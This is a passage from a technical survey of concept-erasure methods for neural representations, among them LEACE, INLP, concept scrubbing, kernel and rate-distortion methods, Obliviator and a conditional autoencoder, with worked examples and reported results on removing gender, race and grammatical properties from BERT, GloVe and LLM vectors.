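In general, LEACE replaces each coordinate with its best linear prediction from everything in the vector that doesn't covary with the property. Each coordinate is a separate regression problem, so the answer stays the same if some coordinates count for more than others when measuring the size of the edit. Belrose and colleagues give a single formula for all the coordinates:

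$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}\, W\,(h - \mu)$$

- $h$ is the representation and $\mu$ is the average of all the representations.
- $W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$ is the *whitening* matrix, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the representations. Multiplying by $W$ makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1.
- The superscript $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, which acts as an ordinary inverse but ignores any direction in which the data don't vary. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening.
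- $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the cross-covariance between representation and label.
- $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which are the differences between class averages after whitening.

LEACE centres the vector, whitens it, keeps only the part that lies along the class differences, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original vector. Whitening removes all correlations, so what remains after an orthogonal projection can't help to linearly predict what the projection deleted. This makes the projection the smallest edit of the whitened data, and undoing the whitening converts it into the smallest edit of the original data.

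For a property with two values, the formula simplifies. Write $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ for the difference between the class averages:

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta \cdot \Sigma_{XX}^{+}(h - \mu)}{\delta \cdot \Sigma_{XX}^{+}\,\delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction determines how far the vector moves, and $\delta$ determines the direction. In the example, $\Sigma_{XX}^{+}\delta$ points along $(2, -1)$. This is the direction of the best linear classifier's weights and the first direction that INLP removes. LEACE uses these weights to calculate how much to subtract, but it subtracts along the difference between the class averages, $(1, 0)$. INLP uses $(2, -1)$ for both steps, and mean projection uses $(1, 0)$ for both.

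| Edit | $(x, y)$ becomes | Mean squared change | Best linear classifier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | $(0.2x + 0.4y,\; 0.4x + 0.8y)$ | 1.2 | 61% |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0, 0)$ | 4 | 50% |
| Mean projection | $(0, y)$ | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | $(y/2, y)$ | 1.5 | 50% |

### Why the smallest edit is an oblique projection

Earlier work used orthogonal projections because they move each point to the nearest point on a given line or plane. But removing a property doesn't require any particular line or plane, because the condition $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ specifies only which direction $P$ must remove, not where the points end up.

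If we plot the nouns as dots, with $x$ running across and $y$ running up, the difference between the averages is horizontal, so the edit has to slide every dot horizontally onto some line. Mean projection slides them onto the vertical axis. Because $x$ and $y$ are positively correlated, dots higher up tend to be further right. The slanted line $x = y/2$ follows this trend, so the dots slide a shorter distance to it, on average, than to the vertical axis. A projection is called *oblique* when it moves points at an angle other than 90 degrees to the line or plane they land on.

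If the vectors have no such correlations, the slanted line becomes vertical and the two methods give the same result. *MidSteer* (2026) proves a related result about steering, which controls a model's output by adding or deleting a direction in its activations. Deleting the direction is the same as LEACE when the vectors average to zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

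An even smaller edit is possible if the label of every vector is known. Belrose and colleagues call this *Oracle LEACE*. It uses a regression to predict each vector from its label, then subtracts the prediction, much as the brain studies did. In the example it subtracts $c$ from $x$, which leaves $(s, y)$, with a mean squared change of 1.

### When the size of the edit matters

LEACE makes a smaller change than mean projection, but this doesn't always matter in practice. In the example, LEACE leaves $(y/2, y)$ and mean projection leaves $(0, y)$. Both contain only $y$, so either vector determines the other.

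*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves more generally that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained on the edited vectors makes the same predictions after either one. The proof assumes that the loss has a unique minimum and that training uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). LEACE, mean projection and SAL with all its directions delete the same directions, so a developer who plans to retrain a profession classifier without regularisation can use whichever is easiest to compute.

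The methods differ when the classifier has a penalty on its weights, because training on $(y/2, y)$ and $(0, y)$ then gives different solutions. They also differ when the layers above the edit keep their old weights, as they must in an experiment meant to explain the model. Those layers were trained on the original $x$ and $y$, and $y/2$ is usually a better substitute for $x$ than zero is. However, the smallest edit isn't necessarily the least harmful one for a given task. SPLINCE, a method from Holstege and colleagues, instead chooses where the edit moves vectors so as to preserve their covariance with a main-task label.

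Mean projection also takes less computation than LEACE. It needs only one average per class, while LEACE also needs the covariance between every pair of coordinates, about 590,000 numbers for BERT-base's 768 coordinates, and a decomposition of that matrix. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got similar results from the two methods in amnesic probing experiments, and recommend starting with mean projection and adding LEACE if the control tests raise doubts. That is reasonable for a first look, but LEACE still takes little computation for a model of this size, and its smaller edit is an advantage when the model's weights are fixed.

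### LEACE against INLP and RLACE

Belrose and colleagues compared the three methods on BERT's vectors for the biographies, with gender as the target property. They ran INLP and RLACE with eight settings, from 1 to 100 directions. LEACE has no such setting and removes one direction for a property with two values. For each edit, they measured how accurately a logistic regression could predict gender and the mean squared distance the vectors had moved.

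In the previous section's comparison, only LEACE reached chance accuracy with a small edit. It was also about a hundred times faster than RLACE, because it collects averages and covariances in one pass through the data and then does a single calculation. It can update these statistics as the data arrive, without storing all the vectors.

### Averages estimated from a sample

The guarantee covers only the sample used to estimate the averages. To see how much this matters, He and colleagues tested linear classifiers on new face images after LEACE, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image encoders. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average for each encoder was between 0.538 and 0.554.

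A rough calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose there are two equally common classes, $n$ fitting examples and $d$ whitened coordinates. The error in each coordinate of the estimated difference between the class averages has a variance of about $4/n$, so the squared errors add up to about $4d/n$. With 768 coordinates and 100,000 examples this is 0.03, so on new data the class averages are still about 0.18 standard deviations apart. If the scores are roughly normal, a linear classifier that found this difference would have an AUROC of about 0.55. With 10,000 examples, the AUROC would be about 0.65.

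The fitting sample should therefore contain many more examples than the vectors have coordinates. If all the vectors to be edited are available in advance with labels, as when someone publishes a fixed data set, it is better to fit the edit on those vectors, because the guarantee then holds exactly for them.

### Outliers

A few extreme vectors can shift a class average a long way. Suppose there are 100 singular nouns at $(-1, 0)$, 99 plural nouns at $(1, 0)$ and one plural noun at $(1, 100)$. The outlier moves the plural average to $(1, 1)$, so the difference between the averages is $(2, 1)$ instead of $(2, 0)$. Projecting out $(2, 1)$ moves the singular nouns to $(-0.2, 0.4)$, the ordinary plurals to $(0.2, -0.4)$ and the outlier to $(-39.8, 79.6)$.

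The two classes now have the same average, so no linear classifier can have a lower convex loss than a constant guess. Yet a classifier that predicts "plural" whenever the first coordinate is positive gets 199 of the 200 nouns right. Its loss is high only because its error on the outlier is so large. *Null It Out* defines linear guarding by accuracy instead of loss, and by that definition grammatical number isn't guarded. LEACE has the same problem, since it deletes the same direction. An attacker who discards the outlier before training a classifier will recover the property.

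Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing the average with the *Tukey median*, a central point chosen so that any plane through it leaves as many examples as possible on each side. They prove that after projecting out the difference between the two medians, every linear classifier makes at least a certain number of mistakes. But finding the Tukey median takes a lot of computation with hundreds of coordinates, and they recommend ordinary mean projection in practice. The medians may also differ from the averages, so the equal-means guarantee is lost. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest a simpler precaution, removing outliers before computing the averages. The edit is also worth testing with a classifier trained without the most extreme vectors.

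### Properties with many values

Removing a property with many values can require removing many directions, even with the method that needs the fewest. For mean projection, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used one direction per value, the difference between that class's average and the average of the rest. The last direction is always a combination of the others, so a property with 41 values requires at most 40 independent directions. The table compares mean projection with INLP on BERT's vectors for visible words.

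| | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| INLP projections | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Majority-class baseline | 11.4% | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy after INLP | 9.7% | 10.8% | 33.9% |
| Accuracy after mean projection | 14.3% | 16.7% | 24.1% |
| Accuracy after LEACE | 14.3% | 16.3% | 25.9% |

Before the edits, the probe's accuracy was between 75% and 92%. Mean projection and LEACE removed nearly all of the probe's advantage over the baseline with far fewer directions than INLP, but for two of the three properties its accuracy stayed about three points above the baseline. Errors in the estimated averages or the difference between loss and accuracy could explain this remaining gap. The errors are larger for rare values because their averages come from few examples.

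Forty of 768 directions can also carry other information. Merging values that the experiment doesn't need to distinguish reduces the number of directions. For example, fine part of speech requires up to 44, while coarse part of speech requires only 11.

LEACE also works for a property measured on a continuous scale, such as sentence length, but its guarantee then covers only linear regression with squared loss.

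### Concept scrubbing: an edit at every layer

Equalizing class averages at one layer doesn't stop a linear classifier from detecting the property at later layers, because a nonlinear step can make the averages unequal. Suppose that in one coordinate all singular nouns have the value 0, while half the plurals have −1 and half have 1. Both classes average 0. If the next layer replaces negative values with zero, as many networks do, the singular average stays at 0 but the plural average becomes 0.5, and a linear classifier can use the difference.

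Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE to every layer in turn, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. It needs a sample of text with a label for each token:

1. Convert the tokens into vectors, which are the input to the first layer.
2. Compute the LEACE edit for these vectors from their averages and covariances, and store it.
3. Apply the edit to the vectors.
4. Run the layer on the edited vectors to get the input to the next layer.
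5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last layer.

When the model later processes new text, it applies each stored edit just before the corresponding layer and no longer needs labels. The edits have to be fitted in layer order because each one changes the input to all later layers.

INLP would be unsuitable for this procedure, because Belrose and colleagues report that it damages each layer so much that a model edited at every layer produces gibberish. They used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from Llama models of up to 30 billion parameters and Pythia models of up to 12 billion, and the models became much worse at predicting words. They fitted the edits on about 4 million tokens per model family, using part-of-speech labels from an automatic tagger.

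Fitting the edits takes either a lot of storage or a lot of computation. Saving the vectors for every token at the current layer required up to 500 gigabytes. Rerunning the text through all the earlier layers for each layer avoids this storage, but computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

Scrubbing can also become unstable. An orthogonal projection never makes a vector longer, but an oblique one can. In the two-coordinate example, LEACE moves a noun at $(0, 2)$ to $(1, 2)$. Over many layers such increases can build up, and in some models Belrose and colleagues found that the vectors grew until the calculation failed. (With exact statistics, LEACE can't increase the variance of any coordinate on its fitting data, so rounding errors or unusual vectors presumably played a part.)

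Their remedy is to check whether the edit increases the total variance of the vectors. If it does, they blend the LEACE matrix $P$ with the orthogonal projection $Q$ from SAL:

$$P' = \alpha P + (1 - \alpha)\, Q$$

They choose $\alpha$ to keep the total variance the same as before the edit. Both matrices map the differences between class averages to zero, so any blend of them does too, and the property stays guarded. The blended edit is larger than LEACE's but no larger than SAL's, and in their experiments it stopped the vectors from growing out of control.

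## Removing what nonlinear classifiers can still read

Two classes can have the same average and still differ in other ways. Suppose one coordinate of a noun's representation follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in both classes, but with a standard deviation of 1 for singular nouns and 3 for plural ones, which are equally common. LEACE would change nothing here, and a logistic regression would give every noun a 50% chance of being plural. But values far from zero are mostly plural. The two density curves cross where

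$$e^{-x^2/2} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,e^{-x^2/18}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x^2 = \tfrac{9}{4}\ln 3 \quad \text{and} \quad |x| \approx 1.57$$

A classifier that labels a noun plural whenever $|x|$ is above 1.57 gets 88% of the singular nouns and 60% of the plural ones right, or 74% overall. A neural network needs only two hidden units to compute $|x|$, since $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|$. Leftover nonlinear information of this kind probably explains how a small network could still predict gender from GloVe vectors with 85% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP.

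### Leaks through a many-way classifier

A linear classifier that chooses among more than two answers can expose a linearly removed property, as in the four-cluster example by Ravfogel and colleagues. Put plural nouns at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and singular nouns at $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both classes average $(0, 0)$, so number is linearly guarded. Now take a four-way classifier with one weight vector for each quarter of the plane:

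$$\alpha(1, 1), \quad \alpha(-1, 1), \quad \alpha(-1, -1), \quad \alpha(1, -1)$$

A noun at $(1, 1)$ gets the scores $2\alpha$, $0$, $-2\alpha$ and $0$. With $\alpha = 3$, the softmax turns these scores into probabilities and gives the correct quarter 99.5%. A second linear classifier, given only the four probabilities, can identify the plurals by adding the probabilities for the first and third quarters and subtracting the other two.

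The leak comes from the softmax, a nonlinear function that the model applies to the last layer's scores. The scores are linear functions of the vector, so they average zero for both classes, and a linear classifier can't use them to predict grammatical number. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that earlier work, including "Null It Out" and "Amnesic Probing", had assumed that a language model's last layer could not recover a linearly removed property because that layer is linear.

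For main tasks with only two answers, Ravfogel and colleagues prove two limits on the leak. One applies to simplified classifiers that can output only two probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.1. Stacking one of these on another gives a classifier of the same kind, so the stack can't predict the property better than a single classifier could. The other limit concerns accuracy. Suppose singular and plural are equally common and no linear classifier can tell them apart with more than 52% accuracy. Then the percentages of singulars and plurals that a linear classifier labels "yes" in a yes-or-no task can differ by at most 4 percentage points. If they differed by more, those labels alone would predict number with more than 52% accuracy.

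LEACE doesn't provide the second guarantee, because it limits loss rather than accuracy. In the opening example, a classifier that outputs "yes" when $x$ is above 1.57 would do so for 30% of the plurals and 6% of the singulars.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on the biographies after removing gender from BERT's vectors with RLACE. Ordinary linear classifiers for 15 pairs of professions leaked very little about gender. They then trained multiclass classifiers to reveal as much about gender as possible through their answers, and four to eight classes were enough to recover it almost completely. Those classes no longer corresponded to professions, so an ordinary profession classifier might leak much less.

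### Kernel methods

In the opening example, the class averages of $x$ are equal, but the averages of $x^2$ are 1 and 9. A linear method could remove this difference if $x^2$ were one of the coordinates. A *kernel* makes this possible by computing the dot product of two vectors as if each had been expanded into a longer list of features. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 corresponds to features such as $x^2$ and $xy$, and a Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features.

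Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, extended RLACE in this way. Their method has two stages:

1. Search the feature space for the direction whose removal most hurts a linear classifier there. The exact calculation takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so they approximate the feature space with 1,024 features.
2. Train a small network to convert each original vector into a new one of the same length, whose features match the edited features.

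In one experiment, researchers removed gender from GloVe vectors using seven kernels or combinations of kernels. Before the edit, every kernel classifier predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. When a classifier trying to recover gender from the edited vectors used the same kernel and settings as the edit, average accuracy fell to between 49% and 75%. But a classifier with a polynomial kernel and other settings scored 98% whichever kernel the edit had used, and a neural network with one hidden layer always scored 97%. Against these two classifiers, editing with nonlinear kernels gave almost no more protection than editing with a plain linear kernel.

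The edits did little damage. On SimLex-999, the correlation between the vectors' similarity scores and human judgements fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. With a Gaussian kernel on BERT's vectors for the biographies, accuracy at predicting profession fell from 76.9% to 74.2%.

A small example shows why protection doesn't transfer. Suppose singular nouns are at $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, while plural nouns follow a standard normal distribution. Both classes have the same average $x$ and the same average $x^2$, so an edit with a degree-2 kernel has nothing to remove. But a classifier that checks whether $|x|$ is 1 is always right. Akbari and colleagues also point out that even within the chosen feature space, the edit stops only linear classifiers, so an attacker can still use nonlinear patterns among the features. A kernel version of SAL has the same weakness.

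### Rate-distortion methods

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, train a network to spread each class out until the classes overlap. Their method, KRaM, measures spread with a quantity from data compression, the number of bits needed to store the vectors with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$. For $n$ vectors with $d$ coordinates, stacked as the rows of a matrix $\tilde{X}$, this *rate* is

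$$\text{rate}(\tilde{X}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\left(I + \frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}\,\tilde{X}\tilde{X}^\top\right)$$

The matrix $\tilde{X}\tilde{X}^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of vectors. Setting the entries for pairs from different classes to zero gives a second rate, $\text{rate}(\tilde{X} \mid Z)$, which measures the spread within the classes. The network learns to maximise

$$\text{rate}(\tilde{X} \mid Z) - \lambda\,\big|\text{rate}(\tilde{X}) - b\big|$$

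where $b$ is the rate of the original vectors. The second term keeps the overall volume constant. Without it, the classes move apart internally but the whole space expands too, and a curved boundary can still separate them. If the training shrinks the overall volume instead, all the vectors become nearly identical and lose most of their other information.

In the opening example with $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$, the overall rate is 1.73 bits and the within-class rate is 2.16. If both classes had the same standard deviation, about 2.24, the overall rate would be unchanged and the within-class rate would rise to 2.58. Maximising the objective therefore removes the difference in spread. (This leaves out a step in which KRaM rescales every vector to the same length.)

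However, both rates depend only on squares and products of the coordinates, so they stay the same if every plural vector is multiplied by −1. Two classes that are mirror images score as well as two that coincide, even if a straight line separates them. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee removal, and the edited vectors have to be tested.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues removed race from BERT's vectors for tweets, where the main task was predicting sentiment, and gender from GloVe vectors. They compared KRaM with FaRM, an earlier rate-distortion method by two of the same researchers, and with three methods described above. They used a neural network to test whether the removed property could still be predicted. The last column shows the overlap between each word's nearest neighbours before and after the edit. Half the vocabulary counts as neighbours, so random vectors score 0.5.

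| | Race accuracy | Sentiment accuracy | Gender accuracy | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 87.7% | 75.5% | 100% | 1.00 |
| INLP | 69.5% | 75.1% | 86.3% | 0.85 |
| RLACE | 82.1% | 75.5% | 95.5% | 0.93 |
| Kernel erasure | 80.1% | 75.0% | 63.5% | 0.62 |
| FaRM | 54.2% | 74.8% | 53.9% | 0.65 |
| KRaM | 54.0% | 72.4% | 52.6% | 0.65 |

The rate-distortion methods brought race and gender accuracy close to 50%. Sentiment accuracy fell by 0.7 points with FaRM and by 3.1 points with KRaM. The neighbour scores show more damage. On another set of word pairs, WordSim-353, KRaM lowered the correlation between the GloVe vectors' similarity scores and human judgements from 0.70 to 0.48. Methods that minimise an estimate of mutual information did worse. One brought gender accuracy to 50.2%, but the correlation fell to 0.10.

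(Kernel erasure scored 63.5% for gender here but 97% in the tests by Ravfogel and colleagues. The two groups may have tested different outputs of the method, since Ravfogel and colleagues used vectors that the second network had mapped back to the original space.)

KRaM can also remove a property measured on several continuous scales at once, by giving pairs with similar labels more weight. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used it to remove scores for six religious categories from GPT-3.5 vectors of online comments. This lowered a toxicity classifier's accuracy only from 93.2% to 92.1%.

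The near-chance results for race and gender depended on which classifier was used as the attacker. Akbari and colleagues attacked each method's output with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the highest accuracy. On BERT's vectors, the best earlier method still left accuracy 8 to 12 points above chance, depending on the data set, and 12 to 14 points above when BERT had first been fine-tuned on the main task.

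### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, targets statistical independence directly. Two variables are independent if no function of one has any covariance with any function of the other. In the opening example, $x$ has zero covariance with number but $x^2$ does not. The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) combines the squared covariances over a large family of smooth functions. Its estimate from $n$ examples is

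$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{trace}(KHLH)$$

where $K$ holds the kernel similarity of each pair of representations, $L$ holds the similarity of their labels, and $H$ subtracts averages. The estimate is high when examples with similar representations also tend to have similar labels. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent.

This is a stricter aim than kernel erasure has. Kernel erasure expands the vector into features and then blocks linear classifiers, while Obliviator trains a network whose output should have no covariance with the property even after an attacker expands it into features. In each round, the network minimises

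$$\text{HSIC}(\tilde{X}, Z) - \tau_0\,\text{HSIC}(\tilde{X}, X) - \tau_1\,\text{HSIC}(\tilde{X}, X_{\text{in}}) - \tau_2\,\text{HSIC}(\tilde{X}, Y)$$

Here $\tilde{X}$ is the network's output, $Z$ the target property, $X$ the original representation, $X_{\text{in}}$ the input to the current round and $Y$ the main-task label. The $\tau$ weights set how strongly the method preserves each kind of information. If there are no main-task labels, the method drops the last term.

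A second step prepares the input for the next round by finding functions of $\tilde{X}$ that covary strongly with the information to be kept but have zero covariance with the target property. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution. Akbari and colleagues use many small rounds because the terms of the objective compete, and a single long optimisation would probably lose the weaker parts of the useful information.

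Akbari and colleagues removed gender from BERT vectors of biographies and race from BERT vectors of two sets of tweets. Obliviator brought the strongest attacker close to chance in every setting and kept higher main-task accuracy than the other methods at each level of removal. On the tweets, it lost very little accuracy when it had main-task labels. The loss was more noticeable without them, because the method then has no way to identify which parts of the original information the task needs. Removing race also reduced sentiment accuracy more on a biased sample, in which 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, than on balanced data.

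On the biographies, profession accuracy fell less for vectors from Llama and DeepSeek models than for BERT's. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on how a model arranges its information, as well as on how gender and profession are related in the world.

### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues keep HSIC for the removal but replace the terms that preserve information. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses its input into a code and a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code. In their version, the decoder also receives the value of the target property:

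$$L = \lVert X - d(\tilde{X}, Z) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(\tilde{X}, Z), \qquad \tilde{X} = e(X)$$

The decoder $d$ gets the property separately, so the encoder $e$ only has to store everything else that $d$ needs. Training uses no main-task labels and no adversary.

Simai and colleagues show that reconstruction is the right objective once the code is independent of the property. In that case

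$$I(X; \tilde{X}) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid \tilde{X}, Z)$$

The left side is the information the code keeps about the original vector. The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second is the uncertainty about the vector that remains once the code and the property are known, and it is zero when reconstruction is perfect. A code that is independent of the property and allows perfect reconstruction therefore keeps as much information about the vector as any independent code can. HSIC is a less suitable measure of this information, because shrinking a code by a constant factor changes its HSIC with the original vector but not the information it contains.

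Suppose each noun in the opening example has a second coordinate, $1$ for plurals and $-1$ for singulars. The encoder can use this coordinate to identify the class and output $x$ divided by that class's standard deviation. A plural at $(4.5, 1)$ gets the code 1.5. The codes follow a standard normal distribution in both classes, so no classifier can use them to predict number. A decoder given the label "plural" can still multiply the code by 3 and recover $(4.5, 1)$.

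Without the second coordinate, the same result is impossible. A noun at $x = 1.5$ could belong to either class, so its vector doesn't determine which standard deviation the encoder should divide by. For perfect reconstruction, the encoder would have to keep all of $x$, from which a classifier can predict the noun's number with 74% accuracy. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the original vector fully determines the property. That is nearly true of gender in the biographies, where classifiers can predict it with over 99% accuracy, but less so of race in the tweets. The proof also assumes that the property is independent of everything worth keeping.

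Simai and colleagues compared profession accuracy on the biographies at similar levels of gender removal. Always guessing the more common gender is correct 53.7% of the time. The range for Obliviator covers its versions with and without profession labels.

| | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, original vectors | Obliviator | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | 56–61% | 74% |
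| GPT-2 | about 58% | – | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 84.8% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 83.4% | 66–74% | 81% |

Simai and colleagues trained the attacker, a network with five hidden layers, three times and used the highest accuracy. For each method, they trained five versions and reported the one with the best balance, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. The autoencoder was also faster, taking about 9 minutes on BERT's vectors compared with 25 minutes for 15 rounds of Obliviator.

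Other attackers gave similar results on the biographies, with gender accuracy between 54.3% and 56.8%. Their accuracy varied more on race in the tweets where the main task is to predict whether the author mentioned another user. A neural network scored 52.9% and a classifier that looks up the most similar training examples scored 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for guessing.

Simai and colleagues also tested independence without a classifier. They computed the HSIC between the codes and race on tweets not used in training, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see how high it gets by chance. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples, so they could expect about one false alarm. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected dependence. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of the 20 samples for one data set and 10 of the 20 for the other. The codes therefore still contain some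 information about race, although it takes thousands of tweets to detect.

### Is complete removal intractable?

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can both stop every nonlinear classifier from predicting a property and preserve other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. They reason that erasing a property is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and that in the worst case a vector could contain the property in encrypted form.

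Suppose some coordinates of a noun's vector hold a string of random bits, and one more bit encodes the noun's number, scrambled using that string and a secret key. Without the key, the extra bit looks random and unrelated to number. An editor who trains classifiers on the vectors, or measures their HSIC with the labels, will find nothing to remove, but an attacker with the key can read the number of every noun. Deleting all the coordinates that might hide a message would be safe but would also destroy their other uses. An editor who knows how the data were made can avoid the problem by generating the vectors again without the extra bit.

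The 2026 methods don't refute this conjecture. Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence between the representation and the property is smooth, which excludes encryption. Simai and colleagues prove what an ideal code would achieve but not that training will find one, and their tests on the tweets still detected dependence. Both removals also did some damage. On BERT's vectors, the autoencoder lowered profession accuracy by more than six points, compared with about one for LEACE with a refitted classifier. Some of that loss may be unavoidable because gender and profession are associated.

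But the conjecture concerns the worst case, and there is no obvious reason why a model trained on ordinary text would encrypt gender. At nearly the same level of removal on BERT's vectors, profession accuracy rose from 61% with the better version of Obliviator to 74% with the autoencoder, so the method caused much of the earlier loss in accuracy. It now seems realistic to reduce a property in natural representations to a trace that common classifiers can hardly use. There is still no guarantee against every possible attacker, and the encryption argument is a good reason to doubt any claim of one that doesn't rest on strong assumptions about the data.

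### When linear removal is enough

Linear removal is enough if everything that uses the edited vectors is linear and gives a single score or a yes-or-no answer, as in the brain studies. If a linear classifier has many possible answers, it's worth checking whether a second classifier can predict the property from its answers.

Anyone who publishes vectors should assume that attackers will use nonlinear classifiers. For this reason, He and colleagues, who study hospitals that share image vectors, test the vectors with neural networks, although the edits they examine are linear. Tests should include a network with several hidden layers and at least one other type of classifier, and the result that matters is the highest accuracy any of them reaches. If the classifiers do little better than guessing after LEACE, a nonlinear method would add work for little benefit. If they do much better, the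 conditional autoencoder is currently the best of the methods compared here, though it shouldn't be the only protection for a data set that could seriously harm people.

Experiments that put the edited vector back into a language model are harder. A linear guarantee doesn't fully cover the later layers, but the nonlinear methods can damage the vector too much for those layers to use. Obliviator and the autoencoder produce codes in a new space, which the later layers weren't trained to use. Decoding returns the code to the original space but also puts back a value of the property, so the experiment changes the property instead of removing it. Reconstruction errors can also damage the model's output. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final-layer vectors of Qwen2.5 7B with decoded ones during text generation, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807.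 Decoding with the original value of the property did similar damage.

LEACE is therefore still the better choice for such experiments, together with a nonlinear probe trained on the edited vectors. If that probe can still predict the property, unchanged predictions from the language model are weak evidence that it didn't rely on the property. A drop in the model's performance is easier to interpret, because information that remains in nonlinear form can't have caused it.

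## When the property is correlated with something worth keeping

Most removal methods target whatever predicts the property's labels. If most nurses in the data are women and most surgeons are men, profession predicts gender, so removing everything that predicts gender also removes some information about profession.

Part of this loss is unavoidable. In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, 80% of the women but 20% of the men were nurses. If there are equally many women and men, anyone who knows a person's profession can guess their gender with 80% accuracy, so no representation can reveal profession exactly and hide gender completely. But methods often lose more than they have to. A representation may store gender and profession in separate features, so an ideal edit could delete the gender feature and leave the profession feature alone, but gender labels alone aren't enough to tell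 which feature is which.

### A probe that relies on the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied this avoidable damage. They say that a feature belongs to a property if it changes when someone changes the property's value in the text. Their main lemma concerns a maximum-margin probe, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. SVMs work this way, and logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it trains long enough on data that a linear classifier can separate. The lemma states that such a probe will use main-task features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. It has four assumptions:

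- The encoder is frozen and its vectors are centred on zero.
- The property's features and the main-task features are in different coordinates.
- The property's features alone separate its two values perfectly.
- Take a probe that uses only the property's features. Among the examples nearest its boundary, the main-task features also separate the two values.

So the correlation only has to hold for the few examples that are hardest to classify.

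Suppose each biography has a gender coordinate $g$, which is positive for women, and a profession coordinate $m$, which is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Some biographies contain stronger gender cues than others. The last column shows the vectors after one round of INLP, which the next subsection explains.

| Biography | $(g, m)$ | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse, weak cues | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
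| Female nurse, strong cues | $(3, 1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| Female surgeon, strong cues | $(3, -1)$ | $(2, -2)$ |
| Male surgeon, weak cues | $(-1, -1)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| Male surgeon, strong cues | $(-3, -1)$ | $(-1, 1)$ |
| Male nurse, strong cues | $(-3, 1)$ | $(-2, 2)$ |

A probe that uses only $g$ classifies everyone's gender correctly, and the nearest biographies are 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that weights $g$ and profession equally, with weights $(1, 1)$, is also always right, but its nearest biographies are 1.41 units away. Maximum-margin training therefore produces the second probe, although using profession doesn't make it more accurate.

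The proof works by tilting the gender-only probe by a small angle $\theta$, which changes its score to $g\cos\theta + m\sin\theta$. For the weak-cue nurse, this is $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$. The cosine falls by only about $\theta^2/2$ while the sine rises by about $\theta$, so a small enough tilt always moves the nearest examples further from the boundary. A 10-degree tilt moves them from a distance of 1 to 1.16. Some other examples may move closer, but they start far enough away that a small tilt doesn't make them the nearest.

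Kumar and colleagues prove that the fourth assumption is also necessary when the property has only one coordinate. A single female surgeon with weak cues, at $(1, -1)$, would make the probe ignore profession. Such examples are likely in a large data set, so the lemma may not apply there exactly. But large data sets are also noisy, so the property's own features rarely predict it perfectly. Using correlated features can then make a probe more accurate, so training favors them even more strongly.

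### One projection mixes the features

INLP projects out the direction of the probe's weights. In the example, this is $(1, 1)$:

$$(g,\, m) \;\rightarrow\; \left(\frac{g - m}{2},\; \frac{m - g}{2}\right)$$

The profession coordinate now depends on gender. Before the edit, a profession classifier that predicts "nurse" whenever the second coordinate is positive ignored gender and was right about everyone. Afterwards, it labels the female nurse with strong cues a surgeon and the male surgeon with strong cues a nurse. The two people with weak cues are exactly on its boundary. Among the other four, it labels every woman a surgeon and every man a nurse, so its predictions for them now depend only on gender.

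A second round of INLP would find gender along $(1, -1)$ and remove that direction too, leaving every vector at $(0, 0)$.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this mixing happens whenever the probe uses both kinds of feature. Later projections can't undo it, because each projection discards part of the vector. In the less likely case that the probe uses only main-task features, the first projection damages those features and leaves the property intact.

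### Why adversarial training can keep the property

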